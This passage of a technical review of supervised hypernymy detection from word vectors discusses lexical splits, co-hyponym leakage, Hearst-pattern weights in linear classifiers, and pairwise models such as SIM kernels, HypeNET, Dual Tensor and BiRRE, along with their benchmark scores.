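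Removing the test terms left 40,636 training pairs, of which 8,776 involved co-hyponyms of the test terms. Sadkovskii and colleagues compared the effect of removing those pairs with that of removing the same number of other pairs or of random pairs. This controlled for the amount of training data, and the test set stayed the same. They measured MRR after the WordNet training and again after further training on 1,500 separate terms from the competition.

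| Also removed from training | After WordNet | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.31 | 52.21 |
| All pairs with co-hyponyms | 38.93 | 49.72 |
| As many pairs without co-hyponyms | 41.55 | 51.54 |
| As many random pairs | 39.72 | 51.47 |

Removing the co-hyponyms gave the lowest score in both columns. Sadkovskii and colleagues conclude that co-hyponyms inflate the results, but the effect is small and irregular. After the WordNet training, removing all the co-hyponyms lowered the score by only 0.4 points. The larger gap of 2.6 points arises mainly because the score rose when other pairs were removed. Removing three quarters of the co-hyponyms gave 38.01, lower than the score for removing all of them. After further training, removing three quarters of them gave 51.18, higher than removing the same number of other pairs (50.78) or random pairs (50.22).

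The results for the two main conditions, with all co-hyponyms removed and with the same number of other pairs removed, also appear to come from one training run each. When Sadkovskii and colleagues repeated an earlier team's procedure as closely as they could, they got 38.82 instead of the reported 37.66, and 50.11 instead of 51.59. These differences between runs of nominally the same procedure are about as large as most of the effects in the table.

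Sadkovskii and colleagues have better evidence from a second experiment, in which the training prompts included a dictionary definition of each word and the test prompts had none. This mismatch lowered the MRR to 36.66. Deleting only the definitions of the co-hyponyms, about 14% of the pairs, raised it to 39.73, while deleting the same number of definitions from other pairs left it at 36.41. Deleting co-hyponym definitions also gave the higher score when a quarter, half or three quarters as many were deleted. The model therefore seems to draw more on a test term's co-hyponyms than on other training words. After the further training, however, the difference disappeared, with scores of 51.21 and 51.29.

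The leak's small size is not very surprising. Many test terms have several accepted hypernyms at different levels, so the model can still learn some of them from more distantly related terms. It also learned a great deal about concepts such as tigers during pretraining. A classifier trained from scratch on fixed word vectors lacks this pretraining, so these results are weak evidence of how much co-hyponyms help it.

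### Known words in practical use

Shwartz and colleagues object that a lexical split is unlike most applications, where at least one word of a new pair has appeared in the training set. If *animal* was a hypernym in most of its training pairs, it is more likely than an average word to be one again. They consider this "prior probability" legitimate information. They also suspect that pairs of two unseen words are too rare to justify training under this restriction. Their own system learns from phrases that connect the two words. With a random split, it learned specific phrases such as "X is Y published", which suits magazines. With a lexical split, it learned only the general "X is Y", which also matches sentences like "chocolate is a big problem".

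The objection is sound for someone building a tool. An editor who wants to add *quokka* to a taxonomy already has *animal* in it, so there is no reason to withhold existing pairs that contain *animal* from the training data. The pairs that a lexical split discards would make a good test for this case, since each has one word from the training vocabulary and one from the test vocabulary.

A random split can still be unrealistic. To place *quokka* in a taxonomy, a program may have to compare it with every category, and nearly all of those pairs will be mismatched, like (quokka, vehicle). A word's prior probability of being a category helps the program reject words that are never categories, but *vehicle* also has a high prior. BLESS lacks mismatched pairs, so testing on a random split of it would not reveal this problem.

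The objection is weaker when the score is used as evidence about a representation. As the random-vector baseline showed, a classifier can score highly when the training and test sets share words, even if the vectors contain no information about meaning. A researcher who claims that vectors encode hypernymy needs a test that random vectors fail, and a lexical split is the simplest way to get one. For this purpose, the test can be harder than any application would require.

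Researchers disagree about how often applications encounter unfamiliar words. Sadkovskii and colleagues consider the strict test the realistic one because people who extend taxonomies often have to place concepts whose co-hyponyms are missing from the training data. Neither they nor Shwartz and colleagues count such cases, but Sadkovskii and colleagues point to datasets that could provide a count, at least for WordNet. In these datasets, the training data comes from an older version of WordNet and the test words are ones that editors added later, so the share of test words with familiar hypernyms or co-hyponyms is the share the editors faced.

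## What the trained weights respond to

On BLESS, a classifier given only the second word of each pair recognizes many hypernyms that were not in its training data, so it must have learned something that category names share. A linear classifier's weights give some idea of what that is. Roller and colleagues mostly found the dataset's topics in the weights. Levy and colleagues found dataset-specific words mixed with fragments of phrases, and Roller and Erk mostly found the phrase *such as*. Much of the difference comes from how each group built its vectors.

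### How to read a weight

If each coordinate of a word vector stands for a named context, the weights are easy to interpret. A large positive weight on "*such*, immediately after" means that words often followed by *such* score higher as candidate hypernyms. But there are usually far more contexts than training pairs, so Levy and colleagues used L1 regularization, a penalty on the size of the weights that sets most of them to exactly zero. The contexts with nonzero weights are few enough to inspect.

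After SVD, the coordinates no longer have names, but a researcher can still compare v, the vector of weights on y, with named vectors. One option is to find the word embeddings nearest to v. If all word vectors have length 1, ranking words by their cosine with v is the same as ranking them by their score v · y, so the words nearest to v are the ones the classifier rates highest as hypernyms.

The other option is to compare v with the contexts. SVD gives each context a short vector too, a row of C in M ≈ WCᵀ. In the simplest version, a word with row m in the co-occurrence table M gets the short vector y = Cᵀm, apart from scaling, so

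v · y = v · (Cᵀm) = (Cv) · m.

Each entry of Cv is the dot product of v with one context's vector, and acts as a weight on that context in the original table. Roller and colleagues projected their weights back onto the original contexts. Roller and Erk used a nearly equivalent method, ranking contexts by their cosine with v.

### Hearst patterns

Some phrases state a hypernym relation almost outright. Hearst (1992), in *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora*, gives the example "The bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang, is plucked". Readers who have never heard of a Bambara ndang will infer that it is a kind of bow lute. Hearst listed six patterns of this sort:

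- Y such as X
- such Y as X
- X or other Y
- X and other Y
- Y including X
- Y especially X

Each match links two particular words, so one sentence can establish a pair, but the two words have to occur together in the right phrase. Hearst searched an encyclopedia of 8.6 million words and found 7,067 sentences containing *such as*, but only 152 relations in which neither noun had a modifier.

Word vectors record each word's contexts separately, so they lose the link between the two words in a pattern match. Suppose a text contains "animals such as cats" and each context is a neighbouring word with its position. *Animals* gets a count for "*such*, one word after", and *cats* gets a count for "*such*, two words before". Levy and colleagues describe these counts as relics of the pattern, since neither connects *animals* with *cats*. "Animals such as dogs" adds the same count to *animals*, and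 "pets such as cats" adds the same count to *cats*. The vectors record that *animal* often introduces examples and that *cat* often is one, but not that a cat is an example of an animal.

This argument holds for contexts defined by position, but not for all contexts of single words. Roller and Erk used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical links in a sentence, and counted "*such as*, followed by *cat*" as one context. The row for *animal* therefore records which word follows *such as*, although SVD blurs this information by merging contexts that behave alike. A linear classifier still cannot use it to check a pair, because it has one fixed weight for each context. A high weight on "*such as*, followed by *submarine*" raises the score of *vehicle* by the same amount in (submarine, vehicle) and (banana, vehicle). To check the pair, the classifier would have to pick out a different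 context for each x, namely "*such as*, followed by x".

### Topics in the weights

Roller and colleagues inspected the diff classifier with squared differences, which they had trained on BLESS. They took the 250 contexts whose weights most strongly marked a word as the broader of the two, and one of them sorted these by hand:

| Kind of context | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of artifacts | 80 | *repair*, *mechanical* |
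| Typical of animals | 58 | *parasite*, *extinct* |
| Typical of plants | 14 | *flora*, *nutrient* |
| General | 49 | *find*, *worthy* |
| No clear interpretation | 49 | *thee*, *enigmatic* |

About 61% of the contexts belong to the three broad subjects that BLESS covers. Many are category names, such as *insect* and *creature*. Roller and colleagues concluded that these contexts were unlikely to indicate hypernymy in general. They also looked at 250 contexts that were uninformative about hypernymy according to the squared differences. Of these, 200 were computing terms such as *software* and *Linux*. They attributed this to the amount of web text in their corpus.

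They then tested whether the selected contexts were useful outside the classifier, using invCL, an untrained measure that is high when the contexts of y cover those of x but not the other way round. For each BLESS noun, they ranked all the words paired with it by invCL. The mean average precision for hypernyms was .18 with all contexts. It rose to .58 with only the 500 contexts selected by the classifier, but barely changed with 500 random contexts.

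The selection clearly captured something real about hypernyms, which Roller and colleagues took to be inclusion, restricted to the contexts that matter. But some of the improvement may come from invCL favouring category names, which it will tend to do on half of the selected contexts because broad words have higher values there than narrow ones. This could help distinguish hypernyms from the other words paired with a BLESS noun, since most of those are not category names. BLESS has no mismatched pairs to separate the two explanations.

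### Fragments of phrases, and whole ones

Levy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on concat with unreduced PPMI vectors, using every pair in each dataset. Their contexts were the two words on either side, marked with their positions. Roller and Erk also trained a logistic regression on concat, but with parser-based contexts and vectors reduced to 300 dimensions. The table compares the two studies' results on the four datasets both used. The first column shows a selection from longer lists, and the other two show the published lists in full.

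| Dataset | Contexts with high weights, positional vectors | Words nearest the weights, parsed vectors | Contexts nearest the weights, parsed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | *other* before; *such*, *species*, *resembling* after; *invertebrate* before | *goods*, *lifeform*, *item*, *equipment*, *herbivore* | *such as* + *submarine*, *ship*, *seal*, *plane*, *rack*, *rope* |
| Baroni 2012 | *any*, *every*, *social*, *exotic* before; *kinds* two before | *material*, *structure*, *object*, *process*, *activity* | *such as* + *animal*, *pot*; links to *many*, *identifiable*, *determine*, *categorisation* |
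| Levy 2014 | *psychosomatic*, *unidentified*, *specific*, *any* before | *item*, *unlockable*, *succor*, *team-up*, *non-essential* | *such as* + *patch*, *skin*, *tooth*, *feather*; *including* + *skin*, *finger* |
| Turney 2014 | *of*, *such*, *including* after; *their*, *extra* before | *sensitiveness*, *tactility*, *palate*, *stiffness*, *content* | *such as* + *honey*; links to *desire*, *heighten*, *disparate*, *body*, *unconstrained* |

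Some contexts in the positional lists indicate particular hypernyms. *Psychosomatic* has a high weight on the medical dataset because many of the words there entail *symptom*. Other contexts, such as *any*, *every* and *kinds*, occur with category names regardless of subject. Levy and colleagues found the pieces of Hearst patterns most striking and say they appear in all the datasets. But in the published lists, *such*, *other* and *including* appear only for BLESS and Turney 2014, so they presumably ranked lower in the other datasets.

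Roller and Erk used the nearest words to test whether the classifier merely memorizes hypernyms. They argued that if it did, words from the training data should dominate the lists. Very few of the twenty words come from that data, and the words listed for the medical dataset have nothing to do with medicine.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The vector v is a weighted sum of the training words' vectors, so it can lie closer to an unseen word than to any training word. The list was also drawn from a vocabulary of 250,000 words, so if *animal* ranked fiftieth, it would be missing from the list but still in the top 0.02%.

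However, the comparison can detect memorization in at least some cases. Roller (2017), in *Identifying Lexical Relationships and Entailments with Distributional Semantics*, applied it to weights for other relations. For attributes, as in (train, fast), one set of weights had simply learned the colour adjectives that were among the most common attributes in BLESS.

Roller and Erk drew their main result from the nearest contexts. Of the 24 in the table, 13 contain *such as* and two contain *including*, and Roller and Erk report that similar contexts dominate the next 30 to 50 places. The classifier received only vectors and labels, with no explicit description of Hearst patterns. They call it a detector of hypernym features, but add that it does not match true Hearst patterns, because it responds to how often a word occurs in such phrases across the whole corpus rather than to a sentence that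 joins x and y.

### Memorized words and general signs

Levy and colleagues stress memorization, while Roller and Erk argue that concat performs well because it learns general signs that a word is a hypernym, which also apply to words it has not seen.

The two accounts are compatible, and one set of weights can contain both memorized words and general signs. Suppose there are only three contexts: *such as*, *fur* and *engine*. *Animal* occurs with the first two and *vehicle* with the first and third. Three training pairs end in *animal* and one in *vehicle*. Leaving out the negatives and counting each pair equally, the weights are 3 · ⟨1, 1, 0⟩ + ⟨1, 0, 1⟩ = ⟨4, 3, 1⟩. Candidate hypernyms then score as follows:

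| Word | From *such as* | From *fur* | From *engine* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *animal*, in three training pairs | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| *vehicle*, in one training pair | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| *fruit*, not in training | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| *rabbit*, not in training | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With a threshold of 3.5, the classifier accepts *fruit*, which was not in its training data. This is the behaviour Roller and Erk wanted to explain. But *animal* gets three extra points from a context that has a high weight only because *animal* occurred so often. This is the memorization Levy and colleagues describe, and it nearly makes the classifier accept *rabbit* as a hypernym. Someone who looked only at the largest weight, which belongs to *such as*, would miss it.

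The contexts in the published lists support different explanations of a high score. *Psychosomatic* supports memorization because it singles out one frequent hypernym. *Such as*, *any* and *kinds* support the recognition of category names because they do not depend on the subject. Topical contexts such as *parasite* and *repair* fit neither explanation fully. They could help a classifier recognize *rodent* or *appliance* without having seen either word in training, but they would not help it recognize *emotion*.

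None of the lists supports the third explanation, that the classifier has learned the relation between the words. A linear classifier over concat could not produce a list that did, because each of its weights applies to only one of the two words. The squared differences that Roller and colleagues used involve both words, but the computing terms that stood out there are hard to interpret as signs of a relation.

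Scores on new words also suggest that the classifier learns general signs of hypernymy. Roller trained a linear classifier on the dataset of Shwartz and colleagues, who had used ready-made embeddings with a window of ten words. With his parser-based vectors, the F1 of concat rose from their .637 to .836 on the lexical split, where memorizing words could not help. The gain on the random split was smaller, from .746 to .892. His vectors also came from a different corpus and a different method, and he gave words missing from his vocabulary a vector of zeros, which could help a classifier if such words were more common under one label. But when the corpus and method were held fixed, on the four datasets in the table, concat still generally did better with narrower windows, and best with parser-based contexts.

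General signs of this kind do not resolve Levy and colleagues' doubt about whether the contexts of single words can show how two words are related. Levy and colleagues suggested adding textual patterns that connect x with y. *Hearst Patterns Revisited* (2018) partly supports this suggestion. It found that methods based on such patterns substantially outperformed inclusion measures on several benchmarks, and concluded that the patterns provide information that inclusion measures do not yet capture. But it did not compare these methods with trained classifiers.

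### How far the lists depend on the set-up

Inspecting the weights can only reveal contexts that the vectors include. Roller and colleagues used single nouns, adjectives and verbs as contexts, which excluded the phrase *such as*. Levy and colleagues used positional contexts, which split the phrase into *such* and *as*. Roller and Erk had the parser treat *such as* as a single link between two nouns. In "animals, such as cats and dogs", their parser also linked *animals* directly to *dogs*, despite the words between them. They think this is one reason their signal was stronger. They think another is that reduced vectors pool similar contexts, such as "*such as* + *ship*" and "*such as* + *submarine*", whereas in unreduced vectors each context has its own weight.

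L1 regularization can exaggerate this difference. When several contexts carry much the same information, it tends to keep one and set the others' weights to zero. So *such* may still be informative even if it is missing from a list.

The labels also affect which contexts rank highest. On Turney 2014, only one of the six nearest contexts contained *such as*. Roller and Erk suspected that the dataset mixed too many relations, so they retrained the classifier with only hypernym pairs as positives. Contexts with *such as* then rose to the top, along with some that reflect the consumer goods in the data, such as "retailer of". On the Baroni set, they attributed the scarcity of *such as* to the shuffled negatives.

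A clear list of contexts doesn't mean that the classifier works well. All six contexts for the medical dataset are pieces of Hearst patterns, but concat's F1 there was only .218, compared with .140 from accepting every pair. On the Baroni set, only two of the six contexts are pieces of Hearst patterns, but concat's F1 was .794, compared with .667 from accepting every pair.

Published lists also show only a selection of the neighbours and weights. Five or six neighbours indicate the direction of the weights, but not how much of a typical score those neighbours account for. In his later work on several relations, Roller examined 40 sets of weights and printed the eight he found "most interesting", leaving out other hypernymy sets that resembled the earlier results.

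The *such as* explanation could be tested directly by deleting all the contexts that contain pieces of Hearst patterns, rebuilding the vectors and retraining the classifier. None of the three inspections did this. If F1 on new words fell much further than it did after deleting random contexts of equal frequency, that would mean the classifier depends on those phrases. If F1 hardly changed, the phrases would be only one of several signs a classifier can use to recognize a category name.

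## Classifiers redesigned to compare the two words

A classifier that scores a pair by adding one number for x to another for y cannot learn which words belong together. Researchers have therefore designed classifiers that use the two words jointly, and these usually score higher on new words. On a dataset with mismatched pairs among its negatives, part of the improvement clearly comes from comparing the words. Most later designs have results only on data without such pairs, where a classifier can also improve just by recognizing category names better.

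### Two kernels that include the similarity of x and y

Levy and colleagues followed their negative results with two SVM kernels that contain the missing dot product x · y. One is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called Gaussian, applied to diff:

K_RBF = exp(−|(y − x) − (ys − xs)|² / σ²)

It compares the difference vector of a new pair with that of a support pair (xs, ys), and σ controls how fast the value falls with distance. Since all the word vectors have length 1, expanding the square gives

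K_RBF = exp[(2/σ²)(x · y + xs · ys + x · xs + y · ys − x · ys − y · xs − 2)].

(The expansion in the paper has a minus sign in front. This must be a slip, since it would give identical pairs the lowest value.)

Levy and colleagues designed the other kernel, SIM, themselves:

K_SIM = (x · y · xs · ys)^(α/2) · (x · xs · y · ys)^((1−α)/2)

The first factor measures how similar the words are within each pair, and the second measures how similar the two pairs are to each other. The parameter α sets their relative weight.

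An SVM adds up the kernel values over all support pairs, each with its coefficient β. Because x · y is the same for every support pair, it comes out of the sum:

score = (x · y)^(α/2) · Σ β (xs · ys)^(α/2) (x · xs · y · ys)^((1−α)/2)

The similarity of x and y therefore multiplies the evidence from the training pairs. Suppose the sum is 1.0 for both (car, vehicle) and (banana, vehicle), α is 0.5, and the cosines are .50 and .05. The scores are then .84 and .47, and a threshold of .6 separates the pairs. A low cosine can only shrink a score towards zero, so it can cause a rejection only if the threshold is above zero. The RBF kernel works the same way, with exp(2x · y/σ²) as the common factor.

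With these kernels, match error fell from 0.935 to 0.618 times recall, where the lower figure pools results from both kernels. At a recall of 0.80, this is a drop from accepting 75% of mismatched pairs to accepting 49%. The improvement is large, but it does not by itself prove that the classifiers compare the words, because an additive classifier could in principle accept only about 32% at the same recall.

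The F1 scores below come from lexical splits, and the first column repeats the F1 from accepting every pair.

| Dataset | Always yes | Linear, concat | Linear, diff | RBF, diff | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | .461 | .367 | .187 | .407 | .332 |
| BLESS | .168 | .634 | .665 | .636 | .687 |
| Baroni 2012 | .667 | .745 | .769 | .848 | .859 |
| Turney 2014 | .704 | .696 | .694 | .691 | .641 |
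| Levy 2014 | .140 | .229 | .219 | .252 | .244 |

Levy and colleagues call the gains incremental and attribute part of them to the kernels' non-linearity. "Incremental" fits the results on BLESS and Levy 2014, where the better new kernel beats the better linear SVM by .022 and .023. On Kotlerman 2010 and Turney 2014, none of the four SVMs scores as high as accepting every pair would, so the differences between them mean little. But on Baroni 2012 the gain is .090, which nearly doubles the margin over accepting every pair.

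### Why similarity helps with shuffled negatives

The shuffled negatives in the Baroni set mostly pair unrelated words, so x · y identifies many of them directly. Similarity is less useful in BLESS, because many of the negatives are co-hyponyms.

The linear SVMs beat the score for always answering yes by .078 and .102, although an additive classifier should do poorly at separating true pairs from an exact shuffle of them. One reason is that a third of the negatives are reversed pairs, which an additive classifier can reject. The lexical split also makes the shuffle inexact, because a hypernym that occurs equally often in true and false pairs in the full set may occur mostly in true pairs in the training half.

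A classifier that perfectly identified related pairs, but had no information about which word was broader, would have an F1 of about .86 on this set. One that always identified the broader word, but accepted all the shuffled pairs, would have an F1 of about .75.

The linear SVMs scored .745 and .769, and SIM scored .859. A classifier that perfectly identified related words could match SIM's score without using any information about direction. SIM probably did use some, since a plain cosine threshold identifies related words far from perfectly and scores only .788.

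Roller and Erk provide better evidence. Their experiments also shared no words between training and test, and on this set SIM scored .893 and their own model scored .901. No classifier that ignores direction could score much above .86, so both classifiers must have combined direction with some information about whether the words are related.

This is still a fairly easy test of relatedness, because shuffling mostly pairs words from different subjects. A classifier that rejects (banana, vehicle) because the words have low cosine similarity might still accept (robin, mammal), since both words concern animals.

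### Roller and Erk's iterative model

Roller and Erk wanted to keep what concat does well, which is to detect signs that a word is a hypernym, and add a comparison of the two words. Their model works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on concat. Take v, its weights on the second word, and scale v to length 1.
2. Compute four numbers for each pair: the similarity x · y, the hypernym score v · y, the same score for the other word, v · x, and the difference v · (y − x).
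3. Remove the direction v from every word vector z by replacing it with z − (z · v)v, and rescale the result to length 1.
4. Train a new concat classifier on the altered vectors and repeat steps 2 and 3. Validation data determines the number of rounds, from one to six.
5. Give the numbers from all rounds to an SVM with an RBF kernel, which makes the final decision.

Suppose v is ⟨1, 0, 0⟩, *animal* is ⟨0.6, 0.8, 0⟩ and *cat* is ⟨0, 0.8, 0.6⟩. The four numbers for (cat, animal) are 0.64, 0.6, 0 and 0.6. Removing v turns *animal* into ⟨0, 1, 0⟩ and leaves *cat* unchanged. Their similarity rises to 0.80 in the second round because the vectors no longer differ in how much they look like category names.

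Removing v also forces the next classifier to use other signs of hypernymy. On BLESS, the contexts nearest to v were mostly *such as* phrases in the first round and included many *including* phrases in the second. In the third round they included *free-swimming*, which reflects the animals in the dataset. By the fourth they included *crown* and *victorious*, which have no obvious connection with hypernymy. Extra rounds helped most on BLESS and Turney 2014 and lowered the scores on Levy 2014.

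Roller and Erk tested the model with 20-fold cross-validation, removing from each training set every pair that shared a word with the test pairs. These are the mean F1 scores:

| Classifier | Baroni 2012 | BLESS | Levy 2014 | Turney 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | .787 | .208 | .168 | .676 |
| Linear, concat | .794 | .612 | .218 | .693 |
| Linear, concat, diff and squared differences | .843 | .631 | .240 | .701 |
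| SIM kernel | .893 | .488 | .224 | .707 |
| Iterative model | .901 | .631 | .260 | .697 |

The iterative model beats concat by .107 on the Baroni set but by only .019 on BLESS, where a linear classifier with squared differences does just as well. SIM scored low on BLESS in Roller and Erk's experiments, but it beat both linear SVMs on the same dataset in those of Levy and colleagues, who built nine kinds of word vectors. Roller and Erk built only one, so SIM may depend on vectors that they did not try.

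They also removed each kind of feature in turn. The table shows how much F1 fell on the validation data, so a negative number means that it rose:

| Removed | Baroni 2012 | BLESS | Levy 2014 | Turney 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | .099 | .061 | .034 | .003 |
| Hypernym scores of the two words | −.008 | .136 | .018 | .028 |
| Difference of the scores | .010 | .031 | .014 | .001 |

On the Baroni set, similarity matters most, and the model does slightly better without the separate scores for each word. Roller and Erk explain that shuffling puts the same hypernyms in true and false pairs, so recognizing them helps little. On BLESS, the hypernym scores matter more than twice as much as similarity, so the model relies mainly on recognizing category names rather than comparing the two words.

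The last row gives results without the difference v · y − v · x, which Roller and Erk treat as a measure of how far the contexts of y include those of x. The final SVM already receives both v · y and v · x, so removing the difference takes away no information, and the small drops cannot show how much inclusion matters. Roller and Erk take the difference's effect as support for the idea that hypernyms occur in their hyponyms' contexts.

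### HypeNET: using the text that connects the words

HypeNET, the system of Shwartz and colleagues, adds text in which x and y both occur, as Levy and colleagues had suggested. It uses dependency paths, which are the chains of grammatical links between two words in a sentence. In "parrot is a bird", the path runs from *parrot*, the subject, through *is* to *bird*.

HypeNET collects every path that joins x and y in Wikipedia. It represents each link in a path by a vector that encodes the word, its part of speech, and the link's type and direction. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, turns each path into one vector. HypeNET then averages these vectors, with more weight on frequent paths. Earlier systems treated "X is a species of Y" and "X is a genre of Y" as unrelated features unless someone replaced the differing words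 with wildcards. An LSTM can learn to give the two paths similar vectors.

One version of HypeNET classifies pairs from the average path vector p(x, y) alone. The integrated version joins it to the embeddings of x and y. Both pass their input through a single layer, so the integrated score has the form

score = a(x) + b(y) + c · p(x, y).

The two embeddings still contribute additively, and only the path term depends on both words. If no path joins the words, the path term provides no evidence, and the classifier decides using only the additive part.

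| Classifier | Random split: precision | Recall | F1 | Lexical split: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only, concat | .901 | .637 | .746 | .754 | .551 | .637 |
| HypeNET, paths only | .811 | .716 | .761 | .691 | .632 | .660 |
| HypeNET, integrated | .913 | .890 | .901 | .809 | .617 | .700 |

Shwartz and colleagues conclude that paths and embeddings complement each other. Adding embeddings to the paths raised F1 by .140 on the random split but by only .040 on the lexical split. Much of the gain from embeddings therefore depended on words seen in training.

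Shwartz and colleagues attribute HypeNET's drop on the lexical split to over-general paths such as "X is Y" and rule out memorization. Such paths should reduce precision by making a classifier accept too many pairs. This fits the paths-only version, which lost .120 in precision and .084 in recall, but not the integrated version, which lost .104 in precision and .273 in recall. A network that had memorized common hypernyms would lose recall like this once they disappeared from the test set. Shwartz and colleagues also adjusted the embeddings during training, which lets a network store facts about particular words. The smaller training set in the lexical split may also explain part of the loss.

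Paths are also limited because the two words must appear together often enough. Shwartz and colleagues examined 50 true pairs that HypeNET had rejected and found that 80% had occurred together fewer than 25 times. Correctly accepted pairs had occurred together about 100 times on average. Of the false pairs that HypeNET accepted on the random split, 29% were reversed hypernym pairs, often near-synonyms such as *fiction* and *story*, and 21% were synonyms.

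The dataset also largely fails to test the mismatched-pair problem. Every pair in it, true or false, is directly related in WordNet or a similar resource and has at least two different connecting paths in Wikipedia, so a pair like (banana, vehicle) would not qualify. HypeNET might be good at rejecting such pairs, because text seldom connects them, but its scores on this dataset don't measure this.

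### Later networks on the HypeNET data

Several later designs that use only or mainly word vectors have been tested on the lexical split of the same data. One pair in five is a true hypernym pair, so accepting every pair gives an F1 of .333.

Glavaš and Ponzetto (2017), in *Dual Tensor Model for Detecting Asymmetric Lexico-Semantic Relations*, gave each word two learned representations, one for its role as hyponym and one for its role as hypernym. In its simplest form, their model computes

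f(x) = tanh(W₁x + b₁), g(y) = tanh(W₂y + b₂), score = f(x)ᵀ W g(y),

where tanh squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. The full model averages several such scores, usually three, so that different ones can capture different senses of a word, and applies tanh to the average. It reached an F1 of .743 on new words, compared with .700 for HypeNET, which also uses paths.

The plain bilinear baseline, xᵀWy, scored .532, well below the .637 of concat. A classifier that can relate two words may therefore do worse than one given their concatenated vectors. One likely reason is that the bilinear form has no separate term for how much y looks like a category name. The Dual Tensor model can represent this, because if W₁ is zero, f(x) is the same for every word and the score depends on y alone. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better recognition of category names. The model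 scored .692 when it used the same transformation for both roles, so separate transformations do help.

Glavaş and Ponzetto also trained on the HypeNET data and tested on BLESS, after removing every training pair that contained a BLESS word. They measured average precision on about 23,900 BLESS pairs, where a random ranking scores about .05. Concat scored .097, the bilinear baseline .277 and the Dual Tensor model .487. The bilinear baseline beat concat, the reverse of the F1 result. Average precision depends only on how a classifier ranks the pairs, while F1 also depends on its threshold, so a badly placed threshold may have lowered the bilinear baseline's F1. But BLESS has no mismatched pairs, so ranking pairs with category names first would also produce a high average precision.

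*Scoring Lexical Entailment with a Supervised Directional Similarity Network* (Rei, Gerz and Vulić, 2018) describes a network that uses each word's vector to filter the other's. The network uses the vector for y to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of x, then multiplies the coordinate by that number. It filters y in the same way, using x. In the paper's example, the word *animal* lets the network suppress the features of *seal* that are unrelated to nature. The network then transforms the two filtered vectors separately, multiplies the results coordinate by coordinate and computes a score from the products. It reached an F1 of .837 on new words. Adding ten measures of how the two words' contexts overlap raised this to .842.

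Wang and He (2020), in *BiRRE*, trained matrices to predict one word's vector from the other's. One matrix, Q, predicts the hypernym's vector y from the hyponym's vector x. Several matrices M predict x from y, because a word like *animal* has many kinds of hyponym. All the matrices are orthogonal, so they do not change a vector's length. Training makes the predictions close to the actual vectors for true pairs and far from them for false ones. The classifier, a neural network, receives only the prediction errors, Qx − y and x − My, where M is the best-fitting matrix. Wang and He hoped that withholding the original vectors would reduce memorization.

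Withholding them does not by itself create an interaction, because for a fixed M, each coordinate of x − My is a number computed from x minus a number computed from y. A linear classifier over these errors would still be additive. The interaction comes from choosing the best-fitting M for each pair and from any hidden layers in the network. A hidden layer can approximate the squared length of the error, 2 − 2xᵀMy, which depends on both words together. BiRRE reached an F1 of .898 on new words, the highest of these results.

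| Classifier | Random split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear baseline | .766 | .532 |
| Concat, ready-made embeddings | .746 | .637 |
| HypeNET, integrated | .901 | .700 |
| Dual Tensor | .876 | .743 |
| Roller and Erk's iterative model | .886 | .811 |
| Linear, concat, parser-based vectors | .892 | .836 |
| Directional similarity network with overlap measures | .907 | .842 |
| BiRRE | .938 | .898 |

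Roller's 2017 linear classifier, in the sixth row, makes it harder to attribute these gains to comparing the words. It is additive and cannot relate x to y, yet with vectors built from parsed text it beats HypeNET and the Dual Tensor model by wide margins and comes within .006 of the directional similarity network. On this dataset, changing the vectors can matter more than adding an interaction, though Roller's zero vectors for missing words may also have helped.

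BiRRE's lead may also depend partly on its vectors. Wang and He trained their own vectors with fastText, which builds word vectors partly from sequences of letters, so new words can share sequences with training words even in a lexical split. When they used GloVe vectors instead, the score on the lexical split fell from .88 to .83, a drop about as large as BiRRE's lead over the directional similarity network.

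Wang and He label those two scores accuracy, but the label cannot be right if their main result is correct. A precision of .880 and a recall of .918, with one true pair in five, imply an accuracy of about .96. The same problem affects their comparison of BiRRE with networks trained directly on the embeddings, in which concat has an "accuracy" of .77, though rejecting every pair would give .80. That comparison is therefore weak evidence that BiRRE does better because of the error vectors.

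None of the three papers reports match error. It would be simple to measure, since the test set already contains true pairs to recombine. The result would show whether the newer networks reject more mismatched pairs than the linear classifier does.

### Graded hypernymy on HyperLex

The HyperLex lexical split has 269 test pairs with human ratings. Rei and colleagues report the correlation between these ratings and the predictions, averaged over ten training runs.

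| Method | Random split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, concat | .539 | .399 |
| Cosine of vectors specialized for similarity | .346 | .453 |
| Directional similarity network | .658 | .475 |
| With overlap measures | .671 | .495 |
| With overlap measures and extra training pairs | .692 | .544 |

The network clearly beats the regression on both splits. On new words, however, its lead over a specialized cosine is only .022 without the additional features, which is small for a test set of this size. The extra training pairs in the last row come from WordNet and a paraphrase database. Rei and colleagues do not report removing the test words from those pairs, so .544 may not measure performance on new words.

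On the development set, the last version correctly gave (wing, airplane) a low rating, although the words are related. But it gave (kid, parent) 8.00 out of 10, while people gave the pair 0.52. Rei and colleagues attribute this error, which comes from the interaction itself, to the similarity of the two words' contexts.

In *Relational Word Embeddings*, Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2019) changed the word vectors instead of the classifier. For each of 974,250 pairs of words that often occur together, they averaged the vectors of the words that appeared between the two in Wikipedia sentences. They then trained a network to predict this average from the sum and the coordinate-by-coordinate product of the pair's vectors, updating those vectors during training. Each resulting vector still represents a single word, but it also reflects how that word relates to others.

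Camacho-Collados and colleagues tested their relational vectors on the part of the HyperLex lexical split that their vocabulary covered. A regression on the difference between ordinary fastText vectors had a correlation of .301. Adding the sum and product of the same vectors raised it to .358, and using the relational vectors for the sum and product raised it to .384. Most of the gain therefore came without the relational vectors. Some of that gain may come from the sum rather than the product, because the sum and difference together contain the same information as the concatenated vectors and so let the regression weight the two words separately. Camacho-Collados and colleagues say that their vectors clearly generalize better, but a lead of .026 on fewer than 269 pairs is not enough to show this.

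They mention an earlier system that accepted both (Berlin, Germany) and (Moscow, Germany) as pairs of a capital and its country, because *Berlin* and *Moscow* have similar vectors. A cosine term, which measures the similarity of the two words in a pair, would give little reason to reject (Moscow, Germany), because both words concern European places.

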